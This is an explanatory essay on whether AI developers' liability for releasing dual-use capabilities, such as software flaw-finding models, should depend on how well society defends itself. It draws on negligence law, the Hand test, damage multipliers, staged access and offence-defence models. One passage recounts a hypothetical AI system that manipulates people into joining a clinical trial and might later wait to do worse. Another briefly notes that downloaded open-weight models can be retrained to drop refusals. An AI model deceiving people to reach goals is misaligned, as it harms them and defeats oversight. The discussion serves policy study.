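# Should liability for releasing risky AI capabilities depend on how good society's defences are?

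## What linking liability to defences would mean

An AI model that can find flaws in software can help programmers repair them and criminals exploit them. The companies that develop such models must decide who gets them and when, and lawmakers must decide who pays if a release causes harm. One proposal would make a developer's legal position depend on how well the rest of society can protect itself. Developers would have more freedom or less liability where protection is good, and less freedom or more liability where it is poor.

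Suppose a developer releases a model of this kind, and within hours the maintainers of a hospital records program and a criminal gang both use it to find the same flaw. The maintainers publish a patch that day, and the gang needs four days to build a working attack. If hospitals take a week to install the patch, the gang has three days to use its attack. If they take three months, it has about 86. These numbers are invented, and the damage need not grow in proportion to the time available, since a competent gang can do a great deal in three days. But the developer released the same model with the same precautions in both cases, and the gang had the same skill. The difference was how quickly the hospitals, which the developer does not run, installed the patch.

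Models like this already exist. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic announced in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it first to selected parties, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure. Giving a model to chosen users, usually defenders, before everyone else is called staged access, and the extra time they get is called a head start.

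### Two forms of the rule

Societal defences are protections outside the developer's control that reduce the harm a released capability can do. Examples include fast software patching and tools that detect forged video and audio. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. Under a defence-linked rule, someone measures how good the defences against a specified capability are on a specified date. The result affects either what the developer owes if harm follows or whether it may release the capability at all.

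A drafter using that definition would still have to decide which capability, whose defences and what date it refers to. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can specify the capability cleanly. A model that attacks infrastructure unaided, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code differ in how much harm they are likely to do, but no deep conceptual line separates them. Defences also vary from place to place, so a national average may not describe a bank that patches its software overnight or a clinic that never does. The date matters because defences can improve or decay between the release and the attack.

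Under the liability form of the rule, the developer decides whether to release a model, but the state of defences affects the terms of any later lawsuit by a victim. If defences are weak, the developer might have to pay even without fault, or a court might apply a damages multiplier, which raises the payment above the harm proved. If defences are strong, the developer might get a safe harbour, which is legal protection for those who meet stated conditions. Under the restriction form, a regulator refuses or limits release until defences reach a set level, perhaps letting defenders have the model in the meantime.

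Liability relies on the developer's own forecast of what it will have to pay, which is an advantage when the developer knows its model better than any official does. But as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out, a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to avoid a catastrophe costing several times its worth than one that would just bankrupt it. The paper also describes a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies keenest to release are the ones that judge their models safest, rightly or not. One example would be a developer that is too optimistic about how well hospitals patch their software. Restriction takes the decision away from such developers, but officials must then judge the danger in advance, and good uses are delayed along with bad ones.

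A legislature could also combine liability with staged access. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one that remains. Policymakers choose both how long a head start the bank gets with the AI model and the level of liability for harm. Depending on the costs, the best policy is to withhold the AI model, stage access to it or release it immediately. Liability should be at least as high with a longer head start as with a shorter one, because the bank can respond to the stronger incentive while the attacker still lacks the AI model. But liability in this analysis governs how hard the bank works at repair, which is a separate question from what the developer should owe.

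### When a criminal misuses a model

Tort law lets people who suffer harm seek compensation from those responsible. In the hospital case the obvious defendant is the gang, but gangs hide, live abroad, or turn out to be judgment-proof (unable to pay for the harm they cause), so victims look for someone else to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the candidates: the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the model, and the user who gave it the task.

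Similar suits are already in court, though over violence rather than hacking. By September 2026 OpenAI faced more than fifty consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits, including thirty new ones over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police about the shooter's messages to ChatGPT (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Plaintiffs sometimes sue other companies along with the developer. The heirs of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her sued both OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft (Fortune, 2025).

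The usual basis for a tort claim is negligence, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence has four elements (duty, breach, causation and damages), which Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, notes differ little between American states. These elements can be applied to an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, in which a company releases a model without checking how criminals might use it and without reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage.

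Duty concerns whether the company owed the victims any care. In general, everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property that their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Courts make exceptions, and some have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable misuse of their guns. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, thinks a duty on AI firms to protect or warn would bring some clarity to an uncertain field. Negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so in cyber cases, a firm that loses money to a hacker but suffers no property damage may have no claim against the developer.

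Breach means falling short of reasonable care. In the worm case, a jury would look at what testing the company did and which safeguards it installed. Ignoring an industry safety standard, or violating a statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, would count heavily against the company.

To prove causation, victims must show that the damage would not have happened without the company's failure. That can be hard, since someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model. A second obstacle is that the criminal chose to misuse the model. Courts now tend to treat that choice as relieving the company of liability only where the company could not have foreseen it, which is harder for developers to argue if they have publicly acknowledged the risk of misuse. Even so, foreseeability is open to interpretation, and different states may well apply it differently.

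Damages are the money. They normally cover the loss the victim proves, and a court may add a punitive sum for especially reckless conduct.

Strict liability does not require breach, so the defendant pays for the harm regardless of how much care it took. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the stock examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a tiger. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that courts should treat advanced AI the same way, as an ultrahazardous activity. American law does not yet do this. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, though some states may classify models as "products", which would bring in partly stricter rules. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful.

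It is disputed whether strict liability or negligence is the better standard for AI. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a stranger's crypto wallet. Strict liability for every misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, and developers who expected this would make their models less helpful to everyone. Weil worries that negligence would hold developers responsible for too little. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, and hardly ever whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI companies, checking whether they followed established safety practices but not whether they should have built such a model. If so, courts applying negligence might also fail to examine the decision to release a model that finds software flaws while hospitals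 take three months to patch. How much either standard already responds to weak defences depends on the economics of care.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer that offers hosted access keeps the weights to itself and lets people send requests through a website or a programming interface. It can watch for suspicious requests, check who its users are, correct the model's behaviour and cut people off. A developer that makes an open-weight release posts the weights for anyone to download, and from then on it can do none of this for the downloaded copies. Users with modest technical skill can retrain their copy until it no longer refuses anything, and nobody can recall the copies. Open weights also have benefits, including for safety, because outside researchers can study a model's inner workings in ways that hosted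 access mostly rules out.

Under a defence-linked rule, the difference between hosting a model and posting its weights is largely a matter of timing. Suppose official figures put the time hospitals take to patch software at one week, but the true figure is three months. A developer that hosts its flaw-finding model can restrict access the day it learns of the error. If it has posted the weights, the release-day measurement has to remain accurate for as long as anyone runs the model, so a careful drafter would want a forecast with a wide margin for error. Hosting doesn't guarantee control either, because weights can leak. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

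### Safeguards and defences

The proposal would not measure developer safeguards, which are protections that a developer builds into its own model or service, such as refusals, misuse filters and user verification. A developer that skimps on these may be negligent however fast hospitals patch their software. The state of societal defences matters for harm that gets past the safeguards or occurs after someone removes them.

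Bernardi and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They describe a chain from the development of a capability, through its spread and use, to an initial harm and then the wider impact. "Capability-modifying" measures act on development and spread. "Adaptation" covers everything society can do at later stages, taking the capability and its spread as given. For attacks on infrastructure, adaptation includes detecting intruders early, finding and patching flaws, and keeping backup power in hospitals. For forged election videos, it includes criminal penalties, tools that verify where a recording came from and, in extreme cases, a new vote. This breadth matters for measurement, because an index based only on patching speed would miss the resilience of a hospital that patches slowly but can run for a week with its network down.

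Some protections are partly a developer safeguard and partly a societal defence. A developer can embed a watermark in the video its model generates, but the watermark protects nobody until a platform runs software to detect it. Staged access also depends on both sides, because the developer controls who gets the model early and the defenders do the repairs. Whoever drafts the rule would have to classify each such protection as a safeguard or a defence, or developers could claim credit for it twice.

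### First arguments for and against

Releasing the flaw-finder is more dangerous when hospitals take three months to patch than when they patch quickly, so a rule that treats both releases alike will be too harsh on one or too lenient on the other. Restriction cannot last in any case. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner observes that the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it, and that the hardware needed often shrinks from a world-class computing cluster to a good laptop chip in a couple of years. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Tying liability to defences would concentrate caution in that interval and allow it to ease as defences improved. It would also give developers some reason to help hospitals patch faster, since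 their own liability would fall.

An opponent could object that the developer did not choose the hospitals' patching schedule, so it seems odd for its liability to rise because other people neglect their computers. Patients could object too, because if good national figures reduce the developer's liability, someone whose own clinic happened to patch late recovers less for the same injury. The link may also be unnecessary. Weil argues that liability already "scales automatically with risk", since better defences mean fewer injuries and so fewer claims. An explicit adjustment could count the same fact twice. Hospitals that expect a developer to cover their losses might also take less care, which economists call moral hazard. And the buffer may be too short. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2026 that openly available Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of the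 company's new model within a year and a half. Hospitals that still took three months to patch by then would face the attacks regardless of the first developer's liability.

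## Check whether ordinary liability already responds to weak defences

Weil's claim that liability adjusts itself to risk is easiest to test on a developer that pays for all the harm its model causes, however careful it was. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a flaw-finding model could lead to one large attack on hospitals, which would cost $500 million. If the chance of the attack is 4% a year when defences are weak and 1% when they are strong, the expected harm is $20 million a year with weak defences and $5 million with strong ones. Whatever the figures, the developer's expected bill equals the expected harm. Here it is four times as high when defences are weak, without anyone having to measure the defences or write a special rule.

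The developer could also spend $3 million a year on closer monitoring of its users, which would halve the chance of an attack.

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the attack | 4% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $5 million |
| Harm prevented by the $3 million precaution | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Worth buying? | Yes | No |

A developer that pays for all harm will buy the precaution only when defences are weak, which is also best for society. The precaution breaks even when the yearly chance of harm is 1.2%.

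The same reasoning applies to the decision to release. Suppose the release is worth $12 million a year, all of which goes to the developer. With weak defences, the developer would pay $3 million for monitoring and expect to pay another $10 million in damages, so it would lose money and hold the model back until hospitals patched faster. With strong defences, it would expect to pay $5 million and would go ahead. The result looks much like the restriction form of a defence-linked rule, except that no official sets the threshold.

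An explicit adjustment on top of this would lead developers to spend too much or too little on precautions. If a statute doubled damages whenever defences were weak, the developer's expected bill would be $40 million. It would then pay up to $20 million to halve the chance of an attack, although that would prevent only $10 million of harm. Under a safe harbour for times of strong defences, the developer would owe nothing, so it would skip even a $1 million precaution that prevented $2.5 million of harm.

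### Learned Hand's test

American courts mostly apply negligence to AI developers, so weak defences matter only if they change what counts as reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug was moving barges in New York's crowded harbour when a row of them broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

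The appeals judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* that a barge owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability that the barge will break away multiplied by the gravity of the resulting injury. Hand added that the danger varies "with the place and time", and is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is busy. The owner therefore had to take more care because of weather and other boats that the owner did not control.

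A court that followed this reasoning could treat slow patching in hospitals as Hand treated the storm. When defences are weak, the $3 million precaution prevents $10 million of harm, so a developer who omits it is negligent. When defences are strong, it prevents only $2.5 million of harm, so the developer may omit it. The standard of care in ordinary negligence law would then already depend on how good society's defences are.

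This calculation uses the economists' version of the test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Hand's formula, read literally, compares the cost with the whole expected loss. That makes sense when a precaution removes the danger entirely, but here it would require the precaution even under strong defences, because the $3 million cost is less than the $5 million expected loss. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, also argue that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one modern theorists use. A drafter who wants defences to count would be wise to specify which comparison applies.

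Negligence liability may still respond to weak defences less than the arithmetic implies. Under the Hand test, a court has to decide whether the chance of attack on the day of release was above or below 1.2%, using whatever evidence on patching the parties bring, whereas under strict liability it only has to add up the loss after the attack. Custom may also weaken the response. Hand left open whether a barge needed someone aboard at night, since the custom of the harbour might settle that. If no AI developer checks patching speeds before a release, a defendant can argue that reasonable developers don't.

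The larger gap concerns the decision to release. Under weak defences, a developer that buys the monitoring has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the $10 million of expected harm that remains. It releases the model because it earns $12 million and spends only $3 million on monitoring, although the release costs society $13 million in total. This result follows from Weil's prediction that courts will examine a developer's safety practices but not its decision to build or deploy a model. Strict liability would close the gap without reference to defences. A defence-linked rule could also close it, by making a court or regulator consider whether waiting was the reasonable precaution.

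Strict liability can block worthwhile releases, because developers rarely capture all the value of what they release. If the model were worth $20 million a year to society but only $12 million to its developer, strict liability would keep it off the market even though its benefits exceeded the $13 million cost, while negligence would allow its release.

### Harm that nobody traces to the developer

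Suppose hackers hide their tracks well enough that victims can connect only one attack in four to the developer's model. Under strict liability with weak defences, the developer's expected bill then falls from $20 million to $5 million, and the $3 million precaution saves it only $2.5 million. The developer will not buy the precaution, just as if defences were strong, even though it would prevent $10 million of harm.

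A damages multiplier can correct this. If courts multiply damages by four, the developer pays $2 billion for the one attack in four that victims trace to it and nothing for the other three, so its expected bill returns to $20 million. In general, the right multiplier is one divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. On this reasoning, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts aiming to deter should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

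The multiplier should depend on how often victims can trace an attack, so better defences justify a lower multiplier only if they also make attacks easier to trace. If hospitals start patching within a week but victims still trace one attack in four, the correct multiplier is still four. The expected bill falls to $5 million, which is the right amount because attacks are rarer. If hospitals also kept better logs and could trace half of all attacks, the multiplier should fall to two. But good patching might stop the clumsy attackers and leave only skilled ones who hide better, so that victims traced one attack in eight. The multiplier should then rise to eight, even though defences had improved. A statute that set lower multipliers for stronger defences would wrongly reduce it in that case.

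Even the basic formula can give the wrong penalty. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, points out that defendants who behave better are, in most settings, also less likely to be punished. If courts use one average multiplier for everyone, a careful defendant gains both from doing less harm and from facing a lower chance of punishment, so the best penalty is no higher than the formula implies and may be lower. Some good behaviour by AI developers has the reverse effect, because a developer that keeps detailed records of its users makes attacks easier to trace. If victims can trace half of the attacks that use its model, it pays twice the harm it causes under a uniform multiplier of four. A rival that keeps no records, and whose model victims identify one time in eight, pays half the harm it causes. Setting the multiplier case by case would avoid punishing the developer with the better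 records, but the court would have to estimate how many attacks were never traced.

Juries may not be able to make such estimates. In an experiment described in *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, 353 people eligible for jury service applied numerical formulas of this kind to a series of cases, and few reached the correct values. Many abandoned the formula and used a figure that a plaintiff's lawyer had requested or that the media had reported in similar cases. A legislature could avoid some of this by fixing the multiplier in a statute, but it would have to use an average.

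American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. According to Calandrillo (2012), the Supreme Court presumes that they should be a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages, and it does not let juries count harm to people outside the lawsuit. A multiplier of four means three dollars of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation, which fits within that ratio. But the extra three dollars are meant to account for three other attacks that went untraced, and the jury may not count that harm because the victims are not in court. Calandrillo thinks the Court misunderstands the economics of punitive damages.

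Some harms give nobody a legal claim, even when their source can be traced. Weil accepts that nobody could sue in tort over AI-driven election interference or the spread of misinformation, though Weil doubts that these risks are very large. For a forged campaign video, the developer may therefore owe close to nothing whether platforms detect forgeries well or badly, and multiplying the damages would not change that. Ordinary liability does not respond to weak defences here, so a legislature worried about such videos would need a fine or a limit on release.

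### Losses larger than the developer

Multipliers also fail when the developer can't pay the full award, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer is worth $2 billion, and its model could help someone build a worm that spreads between hospitals. Strong defences would hold the damage to $2 billion, while weak ones would let it reach $20 billion. The developer can lose only $2 billion either way, even if a court multiplies the $20 billion award by four. Liability still gives it a reason to care about defences that make the worm less likely, but not about defences that limit the damage once the worm is spreading, such as offline backups.

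This gap is serious if catastrophes account for much of the risk from AI. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil calls these risks uninsurable and proposes charging developers for them earlier, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. The developer would pay compensation for the actual injuries and punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is to make developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

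In Weil's example, a drug company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them. But the incident shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goals, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

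How much this can achieve depends on how often such warning shots occur. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the most a developer and its insurers could pay in any one case is $10 billion. If there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages have to be $1 billion per warning shot, which the developer and its insurers could pay. If there are only ten, the damages have to be $100 billion each, ten times the most they could pay. Weil uses the same two ratios and concedes that with ten, punitive damages would probably not do enough about the most extreme risks.

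Here, explicitly linking liability to defences could add something that ordinary damages leave out. Suppose a worm does $5 million of damage at one hospital before someone happens to notice it. If other hospitals patch slowly, a court might find that one such worm in 1,000 would have grown into the trillion-dollar disaster, and add $1 billion to the damages. If they patch quickly and can run without their networks, the court might put the chance at one in 100,000 and add $10 million. This would not be double counting, because the catastrophe would never produce a payment anywhere near its cost. Weil's example involves a system that deceives its own users rather than a criminal who misuses one, but the calculation is the same.

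Nobody knows how to tell a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-100,000 risk. Weil accepts that courts would have to estimate the uninsurable risk, and wants technical researchers to develop methods for this. A $1 billion punitive award on top of $5 million in compensation would also be a ratio of 200 to one, far above the single-digit ratio that the Supreme Court treats as the presumptive limit.

Developers might respond by preventing the small incidents that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees this could happen. A company with a hacking model might block the novices who cause small, visible incidents but do little about the experts who could cause a large one. To prevent this, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the small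 harm would also reduce the large one. This condition is sensible, but it requires courts to answer another hard technical question. Strong liability could also lead developers to move abroad, where American judgments may be hard to enforce.

Van der Merwe and colleagues regard tort law as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) rejects this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, but allows that if warning shots turn out to be rare, which is where liability works worst, regulators may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs. By February 2026 Weil's framework also included compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). The insurance does not scale with how well society can defend itself.

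### When hospitals can take care too

The calculations so far held the hospitals' behaviour fixed, but hospitals can also prevent attacks. Suppose that for $4 million a year they could patch quickly enough to cut the chance of the $500 million attack from 4% to 1%. If only the hospitals act, the total cost is $9 million ($4 million for patching and $5 million of expected harm). If only the developer acts, by buying its $3 million precaution, the total is $13 million. Doing both costs $9.5 million, so patching alone costs least. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and a common principle is to put liability on that party.

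Who is liable for harm from AI matters because bargaining over defences would be difficult. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives the example of trains that set fire to crops, where the cheapest remedy is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. Even if the railway is liable, it can pay the farmer to plant clover. This illustrates the Coase theorem, under which the remedy is adopted whoever is liable, provided that contracts cost nothing to make and everyone involved makes the best ones available. A railway can bargain with the farmers along its line, but an AI developer would have to bargain with every hospital that runs vulnerable software and then check that each had patched it.

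If the developer must compensate the hospitals in full, patching costs the hospitals $4 million and saves them nothing, so they have no financial reason to do it. The total cost then stays at $13 million instead of falling to $9 million. Real hospitals would still have some reason to patch, because no court can restore a patient's life or a lost reputation and lawsuits take years, but generous compensation weakens that reason.

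A comparative-fault defence can restore it by reducing a careless victim's compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. *Carroll Towing* was such a case. Hand used his formula to judge the care taken by the owner of the sunken barge, one of the parties seeking compensation. The owner recovered in full for the hole in the hull, because the absent attendant could not have prevented the collision. But someone aboard could have called for the pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

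In the hospital example, making hospitals bear a third of the harm would not quite be enough to get them to patch. If they don't patch, the developer buys its $3 million precaution, which leaves $10 million of expected harm. The hospitals' third is about $3.3 million, less than the $4 million cost of patching. A half would be enough, since hospitals that don't patch would bear $5 million. Hospitals that patch are not at fault and recover everything, so they pay only the $4 million. They will therefore patch, and the developer then faces the 1% chance and rightly skips its precaution.

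Plain negligence gives the same result for a different reason. The developer owes nothing if it took reasonable care, so the hospitals bear the loss and patch to avoid it. This is a strong argument for leaving negligence alone, at least as far as defenders' incentives go, but it is weaker for defenders who do not know how much danger they are in. A small clinic that has never heard of the flaw will not patch it, even if the clinic must bear the whole loss.

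A statute that raised the developer's liability because hospitals patch slowly could undo these incentives if the extra money went to those same hospitals, because they would collect more for having neglected their software. A drafter can avoid this by keeping comparative fault. Weak defences across the country may then raise the care expected of the developer, while a hospital's own carelessness still reduces its claim.

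Patients are in a different position from the hospital because they cannot patch its systems. In *Carroll Towing*, the United States, which owned the flour aboard the barge and had done nothing wrong, recovered in full. A patient whose treatment fails during an attack is more like the owner of the flour than the owner of the barge. A court can divide the damages between the developer and the careless hospital without making the patient bear the hospital's share.

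Comparative fault also leaves out the cost of the defences. When hospitals patch, they spend $4 million because the model exists, and no lawsuit recovers that money if no attack happens. The developer expects to pay $5 million, but the release costs society $9 million. A release worth $7 million would therefore go ahead even under strict liability. Charging developers for everyone's extra security spending would correct this in theory, but a court would have to know what each hospital would have spent if nobody had released the model.

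### Attackers hurry

Gans's August 2026 model of a bank with a head start on an attacker shows why it matters that attackers also respond to incentives. The liable party appears to be the bank, not the AI developer, since Gans writes that liability determines how strongly the bank uses its preparation time. If so, the bank would bear the whole loss from a breach under full liability and only part of it under partial liability.

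Partial liability can be the best policy, even when the bank has a head start. A bank that bears the whole loss has every reason to prevent it, but an attacker who expects quick repairs will search faster, before the flaws disappear. Suppose that moving from partial to full liability leads the bank to spend another $5 million on repairs. If the attacker kept the same pace, this would reduce expected harm by $7 million, a net gain of $2 million. If the attacker sped up, it might reduce harm by only $3 million, a net loss of $2 million. (The figures are illustrative and do not come from Gans.)

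Gans finds that liability should be at least as high when the head start is longer, because the bank can repair more flaws before any race begins. In the main case, a long enough head start makes full liability best. But a head start also keeps the AI model from everyone else who could use it. If they lose much by waiting, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better. When wide availability is more valuable, the head start may need to be shorter and the liability lower.

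These results hold when the bank's initial exposure is small enough. They may not describe a hospital with years of unpatched software, where an attacker can find a way in however quick the repairs are. The model also leaves release decisions to policymakers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) instead treats the AI lab as a player that chooses its own release policy, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds two factors, how widely defenders deploy fixes and whether attackers can find a substitute.

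In the August model, a longer head start raises the liability of the defender, who has had time to prepare. This isn't a case for raising the developer's liability too, and for developers the model mainly supports the comparative-fault defence. A bank that had the AI model for three months before anyone else and repaired nothing has a weaker claim than one that got it on the same day as the attacker.

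A month later, Gans (2026) turned to developers in *Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI*, which considers companies that sell the same AI service to attackers, defenders and ordinary productive users. Liability affects these groups partly through the price. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), a higher price for everyone reduces both attackers' and defenders' effort but doesn't change how often attacks succeed, as long as the target still defends itself. Society saves the resources they would have spent fighting each other. Compensation works against this by weakening defence and raising attackers' profits. A high price also excludes productive users.

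The best level of developer liability balances these effects and can be well below full liability. If a single company supplies the service, attackers' and defenders' access is fixed, and the service is worth supplying at all, partial liability can be justified but full liability never is. With enough productive users, zero liability is sometimes best. When competition is strong and developers can add guardrails that leave productive uses intact, society is better off if they all do so, but each developer is tempted to remove its own if liability is too low. In this model, a law requiring every developer to keep its guardrails would make liability unnecessary.

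*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also finds that a model provider may easily pass its liability on to the companies that build on its model by charging them higher fees. A hospital that buys software built on the model might then help pay for its own compensation. The price effect is weaker still for open-weight models. Their users need not pay the developer a fee, so liability can change what the developer releases but cannot make each later use more expensive.

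Gans's papers show that whether a developer's liability should rise as patching slows depends on who receives the money, though neither paper shows that it should rise. If the developer paid a fine to the state instead of damages to the bank, the developer would still have a reason to take care and the bank to patch, but the bank's customers would need another source of compensation.

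## Judge whether a release helps attackers or defenders more

Before making a developer pay more or wait longer when defences are weak, a drafter needs some idea of whether the release helps attackers or defenders more. This comparison is usually called the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe it as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Scholars first used the idea to study how easily one army could seize another's territory, but now also apply it to hacking and other kinds of conflict. The balance depends on who is fighting and what the attacker wants.

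A drafter has to look beyond the AI model itself to judge whether releasing it helps attackers or defenders more. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six things that affect the balance: what the model can do, who may use it, how easily they can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has and what social setting it enters. The same model may favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

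*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions how useful it is to ask whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because writers have used "offense-defense balance" to mean relative spending, the extent of damage and the difficulty of attacking, and because the goal is to help defence whoever is ahead. That is a fair point about national strategy, but someone judging a release has to answer the narrower question of how much more harm to expect with the release than without it, given what people can already do with other tools. This marginal risk can be negative if the release helps defenders enough.

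### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model to show how the same improvement can help either attackers or defenders. Suppose a program contains N unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average, there are A × (N − D) / N of these.

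If the attacker and defender each find one of the ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them, so few are left for the attacker to use.

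An AI model that helps everyone search better has the same effect as more effort on both sides. In this example, it would do harm if it took both sides from finding one flaw to finding five, but good if it took them from five to nine. The same release can therefore raise or lower risk depending on how much defenders already find, which is the best theoretical argument for a defence-linked rule.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but most software keeps gaining them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows that testing and repairing AI systems' own defences can eventually cover a finite set of attacks, but that if the set keeps growing, at least one may be open at any given time. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated search would decisively favour defenders in the long run if it let them find most of their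 flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They think its short-run effect is ambiguous.

They also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender in this model because it treats a flaw as closed the moment the defender finds it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, concludes the opposite, because attackers with similar tools are likely to find the same flaws as defenders and use them before patches reach users. Software maintainers say they already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use AI tools. Overlap helps the defender only if the defender can install a repair before the attacker strikes.

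Speed may therefore matter more than the number of flaws each side finds. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) presents a model in which a small change in the relative speed of defence and attack affects the chance of a breach as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting the rate of data transfers.

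### Why viruses and voices differ from software

Software is an unusually favourable case for defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research does more to prevent misuse than to enable it. They wrote after OpenAI had released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. They doubted that lessons from software would carry over to AI.

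The main questions about attackers are whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The main questions about defenders are whether a fix exists and how easily it can spread. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many programs update themselves. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the master-key system.

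Defenders can be even worse off in biology. Knowing how to make a virus does not tell anyone how to make a vaccine, and HIV still has none. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, though the report treats the wider question of how to influence the balance between attackers and defenders as open.

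Synthetic media often exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their fakes to evade it, and using it on ordinary calls could require monitoring them and cause many false alarms.

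Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument for publishing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If a law measures marginal risk separately for each release and five developers have similar models, each developer can say that the other four make its own release harmless. A law that binds all five should instead base marginal risk on what would happen if they all released. Models from developers beyond the law's reach should count as part of what attackers can already use, because the law can't stop their release.

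### Organisations that patch late

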